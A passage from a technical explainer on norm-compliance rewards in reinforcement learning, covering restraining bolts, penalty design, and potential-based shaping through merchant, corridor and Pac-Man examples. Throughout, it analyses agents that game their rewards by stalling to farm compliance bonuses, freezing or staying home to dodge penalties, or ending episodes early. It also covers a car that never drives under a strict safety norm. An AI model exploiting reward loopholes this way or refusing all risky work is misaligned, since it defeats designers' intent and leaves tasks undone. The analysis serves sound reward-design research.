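At γ = 0.9, this lowers the limit from 103.14 to about 22.0. With the same discount factor, obeying would then be the best of the paper's three policies for any r between 22.0 and 59.99. The published result therefore holds only if the automaton resets after each violation. The paper introduces resets only later, for the version with penalties, and its definition of the ordinary restraining bolt doesn't include them. If the merchant can count its attempts, no value of r works even without a reset, because r must be above 22.0 to protect the tree and below 21.6 for the merchant to obey promptly.

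There are good reasons to want a reset. Without one, a merchant that has cut down a single tree can never earn the compliance reward again during that episode, so the ban gives it no reason to spare the next tree. It also has no reason to stall, so it would head straight for the market, while a merchant that had kept the rule could still gain by waiting.

### Why the first experiments worked

De Giacomo and colleagues' agents learned their tasks even though they were trained with γ = 0.999, which would normally give them a strong incentive to stall. At that discount factor, an agent that receives a reward of r on every step gains by stalling unless finishing is worth more than 1,000r.

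The difference comes from the rules they used. In the video game Breakout, the agent had to clear columns of bricks from left to right. In Sapientino, an educational game, a small robot had to visit coloured squares in a set order and beep at each one. The party robot had to serve every guest. These rules describe tasks the agent must complete, so their formulas become true only when it has completed them.

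Some of the formulas contain conditional bans. The published part of the Sapientino formula includes a clause that forbids the robot to beep again on a square it has already visited. On its own, this clause would be true before the robot had done anything. But the formula joins it with "and" to the requirement to visit the squares, so the whole formula is false at the start. The rule against serving alcohol to minors is likewise joined to a requirement to serve everyone else, so a robot that serves no one doesn't satisfy the whole formula.

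The training program started a new episode when the formula became true, when it could no longer become true, or when the agent reached a maximum number of actions. An agent could therefore collect the reward for a completed formula only once per episode. The wood ban wouldn't have worked in this setup, because its formula is true from the start and the first episode would have ended immediately. The researchers also describe an end-of-episode marker that a designer can include in a formula to delay its reward until the episode ends.

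The experiments show that a restraining bolt can teach an agent to carry out a complicated task in the right order. They don't test a rule that the agent must follow while doing something else, with a new reward after every step. Neufeld and colleagues encountered the flaw when they used the bolt for rules of that kind.

### Later systems

In their 2026 paper on norms in Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues conclude that a system by Xiao, Li and Wang is also subject to procrastination. The system, described in *Model-free Motion Planning of Complex Tasks Subject to Ethical Constraints* (2024), trains a neural-network agent to satisfy a temporal-logic specification and rewards compliance rather than punishing violations. Neufeld and colleagues infer the weakness from this design and don't report testing the system or calculating with its rewards.

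An agent rewarded for compliance won't necessarily stall. The Pac-Man paper also notes that Xiao, Li and Wang use one specification for everything, and its details matter. If the specification requires the agent to reach a destination as well as follow the ethical rules, it could work like the party robot's formula and give no reward for completing it until the agent arrives. If the agent earns a reward on every step without a violation, it is in the merchant's position, and whether it stalls depends on the size of the reward, the discount factor and how long it can wait.

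## Replacing rewards with penalties

The merchant stalled because it earned a reward on every step that didn't break the wood ban. Neufeld and colleagues' normative restraining bolt gives no reward for compliance and deducts points for each violation. This removes the merchant's reason to wait among the bandits, but an agent that can't reach its goal without breaking a rule now has a reason to wait.

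### How the normative restraining bolt works

The designer negates the compliance formula, so the rule □(β → α) becomes ◇(β ∧ ¬α), which means that at some point the trigger β holds and α doesn't. For the wood ban, this gives ◇(at tree ∧ extract). The formula is false on a road, at a rock and in a market, so the reward there doesn't change. When the merchant cuts wood, the formula becomes true, its automaton reaches an accepting state and the merchant loses p points. The idea goes back to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as something whose violation necessarily brings a sanction.

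A formula that begins with ◇ stays true once it has become true, so the merchant would lose p on every later step, however well it behaved. To prevent this, the training program returns the automaton to its starting state after each violation. A maintenance obligation is still in force after a violation, so the program instead returns the automaton to the state it was in just before the violation. A robot that speeds through a school zone therefore loses p on every step at which it speeds.

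The reset also ensures that later violations add to the penalty. In one run, the merchant had to pass through a forbidden dangerous area but then avoided a second one it could have entered. Neufeld and colleagues point out that it wouldn't have avoided the second area without the reset, because after the first violation it would have received the same penalties either way.

Permissions work by giving back the points that a penalty takes away. In another run, cutting wood carried a penalty of 100 points, but the merchant had permission to cut wood if it was carrying none. A second formula described this exception and gave back 100 points whenever it applied, so the merchant lost nothing overall for the first piece of wood and would have lost 100 points for the next. It cut wood exactly once. The amount given back has to equal the penalty, because if it were larger, the merchant would gain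 points each time it used the permission. If it could use the permission repeatedly, it would then have a new reason to prolong the episode.

For a duty with a deadline, the negated formula is ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)), which means the deadline δ arrives before the agent has done α. The robot with a medicine to deliver by noon now earns nothing for waiting, and it loses p at noon if it still has the medicine. Neufeld and colleagues tested such a duty by taking 50 points from a merchant if it hadn't reached the market by sunset. The merchant chose a shorter, less profitable route and arrived in time.

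### The merchant example with penalties

Putting a penalty p in place of the compliance reward changes the returns of the merchant's three policies as follows:

| Policy | Return | Return at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ | 75.4 |
| Ignore the ban | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ − pγ⁴ | 143.0 − 0.656p |
| Stay | −50γ¹⁵ | −10.3 |

Obeying is better than ignoring the ban when p > 50 + 100γ⁶, the same condition as before. At γ = 0.9, the penalty still has to be above 103.14. But the upper limit of 59.99 no longer applies, because p doesn't affect the return from staying or from obeying. A merchant who stays now earns no points and loses 50 at the end.

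Waiting first and obeying afterwards no longer increases the merchant's return either. At γ = 0.9, 14 failed escapes before the trip would reduce it from 75.4 to 17.2. The discount factor also matters much less than it did. Since 50 + 100γ⁶ is never more than 150, any penalty above 150 protects the tree at every discount factor. Without discounting, though, waiting doesn't reduce the return, so the merchant has no reason to hurry unless the designer adds a small penalty for each step.

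On this map, the merchant can follow the rule and still sell its ore, so it can avoid every penalty, however large, by doing what the designer wants.

### When every route breaks a rule

Now suppose that the agent in the corridor can't reach the door without crossing a forbidden strip of floor. It crosses the strip at step j, which costs p, and goes through the door at step T, which earns R. Its return is γᵀR − γʲp. If it never sets off, it earns 0. Waiting forever is therefore best when γʲp > γᵀR, or

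p > γᵀ⁻ʲR.

With R = 100, a strip at step 3, a door at step 10 and γ = 0.99, the agent never sets off if the penalty is above 93.2. The threshold depends on how far the door is beyond the strip:

| γ | Door 7 steps after the strip | Door 100 steps after the strip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47.8 | 0.003 |
| 0.99 | 93.2 | 36.6 |
| 0.999 | 99.3 | 90.5 |

A penalty of 50 at γ = 0.99 is safe in the short corridor but makes the agent stop moving in the long one. A designer who tested the penalty only on small maps would miss this problem. Raising γ helps with penalties because it gives the distant completion reward more weight, whereas with compliance rewards it made stalling more attractive.

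A penalty far below the threshold can discourage unnecessary violations. Suppose that after crossing the strip, the agent could break the rule again at step 5 and reach the door at step 7 instead of step 10. The shortcut raises the discounted completion reward by about 2.8 points, so a penalty above 2.9 deters it. Any penalty between 2.9 and 93.2 makes the agent cross the strip once, because it must, and then keep the rule. If a designer set the penalty at 1,000 as a precaution, the agent would never leave.

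The range of penalties that work is narrower if breaking the rule again brings a larger gain. If the second violation were worth more to the agent than everything it could earn by following the rule after the first, no single penalty would both deter the second violation and allow the first. The designer would need to make another change, such as adding an exception for the unavoidable crossing.

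### Risk and unlimited penalties

Real agents more often face a risk of breaking a rule than a certainty. If the agent breaks the rule at step j with probability q, and can carry on afterwards, waiting forever is best when

p > γᵀ⁻ʲR/q.

In the short corridor at γ = 0.99, a 1% risk raises the threshold from 93.2 to about 9,320. The formula also gives the largest risk the agent will take for a given penalty. With a penalty of a million points, the agent stays where it is if the risk is above about 1 in 10,700. As the penalty grows without limit, the acceptable risk shrinks to zero, and the agent refuses any trip with any chance of a violation.

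Giving a rule strict priority over the task has the same effect as an unlimited penalty. In their 2026 paper, Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose highest-ranked norm is to avoid collisions. Every journey carries some risk of a collision and staying in the garage carries none, so the car ignores its passenger and stays parked. The car would also break any lower-ranked norm if keeping it meant a slightly greater risk of a collision.

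A finite penalty sets how much risk is acceptable, and designers can also make it too small. Knox and colleagues calculated undiscounted returns for nine published driving rewards. Seven of them gave a higher return to a trip that ends in a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked. None required the car to be safer than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States for driving to earn more than staying parked. If a trip is worth 100 points, limiting the acceptable risk to one crash in 100,000 trips would take a penalty of about 10 million points. With a penalty that large, an untrained car would probably learn to stay parked.

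In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that froze in this way. They trained a small humanoid to follow speed commands over stepping stones and narrow beams. A policy trained from scratch tended to halt in front of the hardest obstacles to avoid falling, and with only the usual reward for matching the commanded speed, it never crossed them. They added a bonus for keeping the forward speed between 0.3 and 1.5 times the command, which the robot could earn while slowing down for an obstacle but not while stopped. Penalties weren't the only incentive to stand still, because the robot also earned reward for staying upright. The bonus was given at each step, but the robot had no finish to delay because its task was to keep following commands.

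Designers can also relax the ranking of the norms. Neufeld and colleagues' 2026 method lets a large improvement in compliance with a lower-ranked norm outweigh a small decline in compliance with a higher-ranked one. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) extends the restraining bolt to permit a violation when the human values behind the norms justify it. A designer may instead set a budget for violations, which limits how many the agent commits without penalizing each one.

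### The merchant that stays at home

In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues tested a map on which the merchant couldn't reach the market without entering a dangerous area. When the only norm was to avoid such areas, the merchant circled near its home until the episode ran out of time, although it earned no reward for compliance.

The 2025 paper introduces the ordered normative restraining bolt, a method that ranks the norms and puts the merchant's own task last. A policy that never enters danger therefore ranks above every policy that does, regardless of what the merchant brings to market, so the circling was the behaviour the method is meant to find. The researchers fixed this by adding a duty to reach the market before sundown and ranking it above the ban on danger. The merchant then entered the first dangerous area, which it couldn't avoid, but stayed out of a second one, even though the route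 through it offered more resources.

The penalties were 15.5 for missing sundown, the higher-ranked duty, and 57.5 for entering danger. The corridor shows how the higher-ranked duty can have the smaller penalty. With a penalty of 120 for crossing the strip, going to the door returns −26.0 at γ = 0.99, so the agent waits. With a deadline at step 20 and a penalty for not having gone through the door by then, waiting becomes worse than going if the new penalty is above 31.8, about a quarter of the penalty for crossing. The completion reward already offsets most of the crossing penalty, so the deadline penalty only has to make up the difference.

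The deadline works because the agent can't postpone it, but it works only once. After the agent has missed the deadline and lost the points, waiting is again its best option.

Some of the other experiments don't test whether the merchant would set out, because the environment, not the reward, made it keep moving towards the market. The 2025 paper explains that the researchers configured the environment this way because the merchant could otherwise get trapped around its home square. These experiments, from 2024 and 2025, demonstrated a contrary-to-duty obligation, under which a merchant that had entered a dangerous area had to give up its goods when bandits attacked. The merchant gave up its goods in the first dangerous area and avoided the second. The runs are good evidence that penalties can handle one norm that depends on the violation of another.

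### Calculating the penalties

In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues chose the penalties by trial and error. For the ordered version, they wrote a program that calculates the smallest penalties that produce the intended ranking. The program treats each norm as a separate objective. For each policy, it records the discounted number of violations of each norm and the return from the task.

For example, on the small map with the wood ban at γ = 0.9, obeying the ban results in 0 violations and a task return of 75.4. Ignoring it results in 0.656 discounted violations and a task return of 143.0. Staying results in 0 violations and a return of −10.3.

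An algorithm called convex hull value iteration finds every policy that would be best for at least one choice of penalties. Of these three policies, it would keep two, obeying the ban and ignoring it, and discard staying, which is worse than obeying at any penalty. The program then picks the policy with the fewest violations of the highest-ranked norm, settling ties by the next norm, and so on down to the task return. Here it picks obeying. Finally, a linear program, a standard method for minimising a sum subject to inequalities, finds the smallest penalties that make the chosen policy better than all the others. The penalty for 0.656 violations has to outweigh the 67.7 points from the wood, so p must be above 103.14, as before.

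For the contrary-to-duty example, the researchers had chosen penalties of 5 and 120 by hand, but the program found that 2.9 and 67.7 were enough. It also learns a separate estimate of future violations for each norm, so a designer can suspend a norm or bring it back without retraining the agent.

The calculation takes a lot of time and memory because the number of policies the algorithm may have to keep grows exponentially with the number of states, and each norm multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton. Calculating the penalties for two norms, danger and sundown, on a small grid took about two and a half hours on one core of a server processor and used up to 256 GB of memory. The calculation has to run only once, before training, but it is infeasible for a large environment.

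The program also finds penalties for a ranking that a designer has already chosen, without checking whether that ranking is sensible. If the ban on danger is the only norm, the program will find a penalty that keeps the merchant at home.

### Putting violations off

Neufeld and colleagues prove that a policy which is optimal for every norm minimises the discounted count of violations, which is different from minimising the number of violations. At γ = 0.99, one violation at step 3 counts as 0.97, while two violations at step 100 together count as 0.73, so the agent with two later violations is considered more compliant by this measure.

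Whether the agent gains by delaying a violation depends on when it receives its other rewards. In the corridor, waiting d steps before setting off multiplies the whole return by γᵈ. If the return is positive, waiting makes it smaller, so the agent sets off at once. If the return is negative, waiting brings it closer to zero, so the agent does best by never setting off.

The result changes if the completion reward arrives at a fixed time. Suppose the agent receives R at step H if it has gone through the door by then. Its return is γᴴR − γʲp. Crossing later always raises this return, because it shrinks the discounted penalty but not the discounted reward, so the agent does best to wait as long as it can and still get through the door in time.

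In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a legged robot received its task reward at the end of the episode for reaching a target, and lost points along the way for joint torques, collisions and abrupt movements. It lost more points when it walked. Discounting makes later penalties count for less, so a reward like this favours standing still at first and setting off as late as possible. A penalty for breaking a rule on the way would create the same incentive as these penalties for effort and rough movement.

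A higher γ reduces the advantage of delay but doesn't remove it while γ is below 1. A designer who cares about the number of violations should count them without discounting when judging the trained agent.

### Penalties in Pac-Man

Neufeld and colleagues (2026) apply the normative restraining bolt to agents that use neural networks. They test it in a version of Pac-Man, in which the agent moves through a maze with 55 food pellets and two ghosts. The agent gets 10 points for each pellet and 500 for winning by eating them all. It loses 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost catches it. After eating one of two power pellets, it can briefly eat the ghosts for 200 points each.

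The maze has far too many states for the earlier program, so the researchers searched for penalties by trial and error. For each set of norms, they tested 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000 and graded the trained agents on their scores and violations. They trained some agents with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return of each action, and others with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly.

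One norm forbade the agent to eat ghosts. Another required it to eat a ghost before its score reached 100. When both applied, the agent couldn't win without breaking one of them, and the duty to eat a ghost had priority. The results are averages over 20 trained agents, each of which played 10,000 games:

| Norms | Algorithm | Games won | Mean score | Ghost-ban violations per game | Missed deadlines per game |
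|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 84.2% | 1,490 | 3.71 | 0.65 |
| None | PPO | 85.2% | 1,498 | 3.64 | 0.73 |
| Eat no ghosts | DQN | 93.1% | 869 | 0.009 | n/a |
| Eat no ghosts | PPO | 89.2% | 839 | 0.005 | n/a |
| Eat a ghost before 100 points | DQN | 82.4% | 1,438 | n/a | 0.12 |
| Eat a ghost before 100 points | PPO | 83.2% | 1,441 | n/a | 0.06 |
| Both | DQN | 18.1% | 44 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
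| Both | PPO | 81.7% | 909 | 1.03 | 0.04 |

Penalties worked well for the ban alone. Violations almost disappeared, and the agents won more often than those without norms, but they scored lower because they gave up the 200 points for eating each ghost. The agent can win without eating ghosts, so this norm never leaves it stuck like the merchant that can't leave home.

With both norms, the PPO agent ate about one ghost per game, as the ranking required, and still won most games. The DQN agent did much worse, winning 18.1% of its games with a mean score of 44, compared with 84.2% and 1,490 without norms.

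The DQN agent may have avoided the deadline, which is a score of 100. An agent that stays below 100 and eats no ghosts breaks neither norm. The averages are consistent with this. In any game that reaches 100 points, the agent has either missed the deadline or eaten a ghost. It missed the deadline in about 41% of games and ate 0.09 ghosts per game, so at least half of its games never reached 100 points. Some of those games may have ended early because a ghost caught the agent. But a loss subtracts 500 points, and the mean score is too high for the agent to have lost every game it didn't win. By a rough calculation, at least a tenth of the games ended with neither a win nor a loss.

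Deducting 1 point per step would do little to prevent this. At γ = 0.99, the deductions for waiting forever total only 100 points after discounting, and many of the penalties in the search were far larger.

Neufeld and colleagues don't propose this explanation, and there are reasons to doubt it. The PPO agent learned to eat a ghost and win despite the same penalties. If the PPO agent's policy was close to the best one, the DQN agent failed to learn. The researchers had also tuned the penalties using PPO. When they added a third norm, which required the agent to stop for a turn after eating a ghost, the DQN agent won 77.4% of its games. A new norm with its own penalty shouldn't make finishing more attractive, although the penalties for the other two norms may also have changed.

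The researchers report that DQN agents trained from images of the game learned no good policies for the sets of norms with this conflict. They attribute this to the delay between not eating a ghost and the penalty at 100 points, which makes it hard for an agent to connect the two. The DQN agents' game lengths and final scores would show whether they were waiting or losing.

A designer can avoid the problem by choosing a deadline that arrives regardless of what the agent does, such as sunset. If the deadline depends on a score or a distance travelled, the agent can postpone it by making no progress.

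### Leaving by any exit

An agent that can avoid penalties by waiting may stop acting. If waiting doesn't avoid them, the agent does better by ending the episode as soon as possible, and the quickest ending may be a bad one. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves an extreme case of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. If all its rewards are negative, the agent will take an action that leads to certain immediate death whenever one is available.

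Suppose an agent loses k points on every step, perhaps because it cannot satisfy a maintenance obligation. It can reach its goal in 40 steps for 100 points, or crash in one step for 0 points. At γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 66.9 − 33.1k for reaching the goal and −k for crashing, so crashing is better if k is above about 2.1. In the 4×3 grid world, the agent likewise headed for the −1 exit when the penalty per step was large enough.

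*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) documents this failure in trained agents. The agents learned by imitating an expert, and a second network set their rewards according to how closely their behaviour resembled the expert's. Depending on the formula, the rewards were always positive, always negative, or could take either sign. In small grid worlds where an episode could end only with success, always-negative rewards worked well, because the agent had to complete the task to stop losing points. In GoToDoor, a task that could end in several ways, agents with always-negative rewards had slightly shorter episodes but completed the task less often than agents whose rewards could take either sign. With always-positive rewards, the agents failed to learn any of the tasks and every episode ran to the time limit. The rewards had nothing to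 do with norms, but the experiments show both the incentive to end episodes early and the incentive to prolong them.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) suggests two remedies: a penalty for ending the episode or a bonus for every step the agent survives. For an agent with rules to follow, the bonus would bring back the original incentive to stall if it outweighed the penalties. Penalising only the bad endings is safer. In the example with k = 3, a penalty of 30 for crashing is enough to make reaching the goal the better choice.

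Penalties can also work badly with training methods that respond to a violation by scaling down all later rewards, as in the spacecraft docking example. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that this scales down later penalties too. A robot that breaks a limit then benefits both from whatever the violation achieved and from smaller penalties for things such as power use. The researchers therefore made every part of the reward zero or positive, and replaced the power penalty with a bonus that is highest when the robot uses no power. In a task that ends on completion, such a bonus adds to c, so the designer has to check c against the threshold (1 − γ)R again.

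## Potential-based shaping: what it removes and what it cannot add

Designers who want to speed up learning without giving the agent a reason to stall often use potential-based shaping. They assign each state a number, its potential Φ, and after every step they add

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the task's own reward. For the delivery robot, Φ could rise as the robot nears the address. At γ = 0.9, a move from a potential of 20 to one of 40 then earns 16 points, and the move back costs 22.

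### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding potential-based shaping rewards leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the environment and the task's own reward. Conversely, they proved that if a designer who knows nothing about the environment adds rewards of any other form, the best policy under the new rewards may be a poor one for the original task.

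Klassen (2016) lists the assumptions in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The environment has a finite number of states, and F uses the same γ as the return. Without discounting, the environment must also have an absorbing state that the agent is certain to reach eventually under any policy.

That last assumption excludes an agent that can wait forever. Suppose the corridor agent starts at a potential of 0, and the spot beside the door has a potential of 150. Without discounting, the agent earns 150 points by walking there. If it then goes through the door, it earns the completion reward of 100 but loses the 150, so it does better to stay where it is. A time limit removes the problem if the potential also drops to zero when time runs out.

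### Why the added rewards cancel

Take an episode of three steps, from state s₀ to state s₃. The added rewards, with their discounts, are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)).

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same weight, so they cancel. For an episode of N steps, the sum is

γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

The agent can't choose its first state, so the second term is the same for every policy. The first term vanishes if the last state has a potential of zero. It also vanishes if the episode never ends, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

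For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the end of the episode has a potential of 0. A robot that passes through potentials of 10, 20 and 40 before the end receives shaping rewards of 8, 16 and −40, which have a discounted sum of −10. A robot that goes from 10 to 5 and then ends the episode receives −5.5 and −5, which also have a discounted sum of −10. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this with a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed for a journey depends only on its start and end points.

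The sum cancels in every episode, so it also cancels on average when outcomes are random. Klassen's slides give the proof state by state. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(state), so the best action is still the best.

### Why other bonuses can change the best policy

If an added reward isn't potential-based, there are two courses of behaviour from the same starting state whose total added rewards differ, say by 10 points. Someone can then build an environment where the agent chooses between these two courses and the task's own reward favours the one with the smaller added reward by 5 points, so that the added reward reverses the agent's choice.

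The corridor is such an environment. A bonus of c per step totals more if the agent leaves later, so it isn't potential-based, and if the completion reward is below c/(1 − γ), the agent earns more by staying. With a larger completion reward, the same bonus does no harm. The converse therefore doesn't rule out every bonus that isn't potential-based. A designer who knows the environment can check a particular bonus, as in the earlier calculations, but potential-based shaping needs no such check.

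But partial knowledge of the environment often doesn't give the designer more safe options. Jenner and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping remains the only safe addition even if the designer knows that some moves are impossible, such as diagonal moves on a grid. Their proof requires that wherever two next states are possible, the agent has actions that could let it choose between them.

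*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) describes an exception for known environments. In a task that never ends, an added reward is also harmless if its expected value is the same for every action in every state. But a designer has to tailor such a reward to the environment's transition probabilities, and it may stop being harmless if those change.

### Why loops stop paying

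Before 1999, designers sometimes rewarded an agent for approaching a goal without penalizing it for moving away. One simulated bicycle trained this way learned to ride in circles. In the corridor, a bonus of 3 for every step towards the door would let the agent earn 3 points for every two steps of pacing back and forth. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the door, the agent loses 3 for every step back. Without discounting, any loop ends at the potential where it began, so its bonuses and losses sum to zero.

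With discounting, the total shaping reward from a single loop can be positive or negative. An agent that stays in a state with potential Φ receives −(1 − γ)Φ on each step. At γ = 0.99, it loses half a point per step by waiting at a potential of 50 and gains half a point per step by waiting at −50. Wiewiora (2003) writes in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that no cycle of states yields a net benefit from shaping, but this claim needs some care when potentials are negative. The agent waiting at −50 does gain points, but it would receive 50 points at once by ending the episode. Half a point per step forever also has a discounted total of 50, so the shaping gives the agent no reason to prefer either option.

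### Why the end needs a potential of zero

The cancellation depends on the potential of the last state. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings, where the first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. From a state with potential 0, the agent receives 100 + 10γ for the first ending and 1,000γ for the second, so it chooses the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

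Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step, but found that this moves the problem to the state just before the final one. The sum then ends with that state's potential, which the designer could have set to 1,000. The remedy is to set the final state's potential to zero and still give the shaping reward for reaching it. A robot at a potential of 40 then loses 40 on the last step, and one at −40 gains 40.

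Suppose Φ measures a delivery robot's closeness to the address. If Φ keeps its value when the episode ends, a robot that crashes outside the door finishes with almost the same shaping total as one that delivers. If Φ is instead set to zero at the end, both robots lose the shaping reward they gained on the way, and only the delivery reward differs between them.

A nonzero end potential also changes the agent's incentive to finish sooner. In the corridor, finishing is worth R + γΦ(end) instead of R, apart from a constant. With R = 100 and γ = 0.99, an end potential of −150 makes finishing worth −48.5. Finishing at step 10 then returns −43.9 and never finishing returns 0, so the agent stalls. A less negative potential, such as −50, only weakens the incentive to finish, and a positive one makes the agent hurry more than the task's own reward justifies.

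Without discounting, it doesn't matter when an episode ends, and Grześ shows that the final states can then have any potential, as long as it is the same for all of them. If their potentials differ, the agent prefers to end in states with higher potentials. This includes states where a time limit ends the episode, because the sum of shaping rewards also stops there.

The same requirement applies to several agents learning together, such as a fleet of delivery robots. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) proved that potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria of a game, which are the combinations of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Each agent may have its own potential. Grześ shows that a non-zero end potential can change the equilibria, using a two-agent game that ends after two steps with a payoff of 10, 9 or −10. A large potential on the −10 ending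 creates a new equilibrium in which both agents reach that ending.

### Turning a compliance bonus into a potential

A bonus of c per step becomes potential-based if the designer adds a payment at the end. Let every state before the end have the potential

Φ = −c/(1 − γ),

and let the end have a potential of zero. An ordinary step then pays −γc/(1 − γ) + c/(1 − γ), which is c. The step that ends the episode pays c/(1 − γ). Müller and Kudenko point out this link between constant bonuses and constant potentials, and it explains why the correction by De Asis and colleagues works.

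With c = 2 and γ = 0.99, the payment at the end is 200 points. The total no longer depends on when the agent finishes:

| Finish at | Bonuses per step | Payment at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 19.1 | 180.9 | 200 |
| Step 100 | 126.8 | 73.2 | 200 |
| Never | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The completion reward is added to this total and loses value with delay, so the agent earns the most by finishing promptly. The delivery robot, which earns 1 point per second, would need a compensating bonus of 1,000 points at γ = 0.999. Delivering after five minutes would then return about 1,148 points, compared with 1,081 after fifteen minutes and 1,000 for circling forever.

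A compliance reward gives the agent c on each step that follows the rule and nothing on a step that breaks it. This is equivalent to a constant bonus of c on every step, plus a penalty of c for each violation. The right adjustment to the reward at the end of the episode cancels the bonus's effect on the agent's incentives but leaves the penalty, so the agent has the same incentives as under a penalty-only design.

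In the merchant example with γ = 0.9, a compliance reward of 110 requires a reward of 1,100 at the end of the episode. If the automaton resets after a violation, obeying returns 1,175.4, ignoring the wood ban 1,170.9 and staying with the bandits 1,089.7. Obeying is the best of the three for any compliance reward above 103.14, and there is no longer an upper limit. As with penalties, a merchant that can't reach the market without breaking a rule may prefer to stay at home.

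Every ending has to include the compensating reward, so the merchant would receive 1,100 points even when the bandits defeat it. Withholding that reward from a bad ending penalizes it, which can be useful but can also make an agent too cautious. In the corridor with c = 2, suppose each attempt to leave fails with probability f and a failure ends the episode. If the agent receives the 200 compensating points whether or not it succeeds, trying is better than waiting whenever f is below 1. If it receives them only on success, trying returns 300(1 − f) and waiting forever returns 200, so the agent stops trying once f exceeds one third.

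This method works because it turns the bonus itself into part of a potential. Adding an unrelated potential to a reward that already favours stalling doesn't help. If the corridor agent earns 2 points per step without the payment at the end, never leaving is optimal, and it stays optimal however steeply the potential rises towards the door. Müller and Kudenko likewise argue that in tasks with a goal, the incentive to finish has to come from the original reward, because potential-based shaping can't create it.

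### The refunded violation

A designer might hope to enforce a norm by giving bad states a low potential. Suppose Φ is 0 while the agent has complied and −100 after a violation, with γ = 0.9. The agent breaks the rule, takes one more step and then ends the episode:

| Step | Calculation | Shaping reward | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the rule | 0.9 × (−100) − 0 | −90 | −90 |
| Continue | 0.9 × (−100) + 100 | +10 | +9 |
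| End the episode | 0 + 100 | +100 | +81 |

The discounted rewards add up to zero, so the agent gets back everything it lost when it broke the rule. If it prolongs the episode, it receives 10 points on each extra step, but the final 100 points are discounted more, and the total is still zero.

Making the potential more negative does not change which policies are optimal. On the merchant's map, taking the wood raises the return from the task by 67.7 points. With a potential of −1,000,000 after cutting wood, the agent would receive a huge penalty at the tree and an equally large reward later, so taking the wood would still be worth 67.7 points more than leaving it. If the task's own reward does not account for a norm, potential-based shaping cannot make an optimal agent follow it. This follows from the theorem, which guarantees that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whereas the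 designer here wants to change them.

The designer could refuse the refund by keeping the potential at −100 when a violator's episode ends. This breaks the rule about end potentials, and a violation now has a lasting cost of 100γᴺ, where N is the total number of steps. But that cost shrinks as the episode gets longer:

| Length of episode | Shaping total with refund | Shaping total without refund |
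|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0 | −72.9 |
| 10 steps | 0 | −34.9 |
| 30 steps | 0 | −4.2 |

An agent that has broken the rule earns 10 points for each further step, as it would from a compliance reward. At the door, it can finish for R + 10 points or wait forever for a discounted total of 100, so it stalls whenever R is below 90. An agent that has kept the rule has no such reason to wait, so a designer who tested only compliant runs would miss the problem.

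Subtracting 100 points at the violation, without the potential, avoids this. The penalty has already been applied by the time the agent reaches the door, so waiting doesn't reduce it.

### Where a potential helps with norms

Potential-based shaping is useful when the reward already includes the norm, for example as a penalty, but the agent has trouble learning from it. The penalty determines which policy is best, and the potential helps the agent find that policy.

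*NormGym* (2026) reports a case where such help would be valuable. It tests agents on tasks with a hidden norm, using rewards of 10 for progress towards the goal and penalties of 20 for violations and 5 for collisions. Without the penalties, two DQN agents with different network designs completed the task in 100% and 98.3% of episodes on a familiar layout. With them, the figures fell to 10.7% and 16.0%. The share of episodes in which the agents both completed the task and kept the norm rose only from 6.7% to 8.0% and from 8.7% to 12.7%. The experiment removed both penalties together, so it doesn't separate the effect of the norm penalty from that of the collision penalty. Shaping might not have solved the problem, since the agents also had to work out what the norm was.

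Shaping could more clearly help in Pac-Man. When eating ghosts was also banned, agents trained from images couldn't learn from the delayed penalty for reaching 100 points without eating one. Neufeld and colleagues propose to address this in future work by adapting techniques such as potential-based shaping. They mention its use with reward machines, automata that issue rewards as the agent completes parts of a task, and expect these to need considerable changes to handle norms.

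For example, a simple potential could spread the late penalty over the pellets that lead to it and reward the required act, eating a ghost, when it happens. Suppose the penalty for missing the deadline is 500 points. Let Φ be −5 times the score until the agent either eats a ghost or misses the deadline, and 0 afterwards. Ignoring discounting and the small penalty per step, each 10-point pellet carries an immediate loss of 50. At the tenth pellet, the agent misses the deadline and loses 500 points but recovers the 450 it has already lost, so the total loss is still 500. If it eats a ghost at a score of 40, it recovers 200 points immediately.

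Potential-based shaping wouldn't stop the agent from avoiding the deadline by keeping its score below 100. If that is the best policy under the penalties, it remains the best policy with shaping, and the agent might even learn it sooner.

### Agents that haven't finished learning

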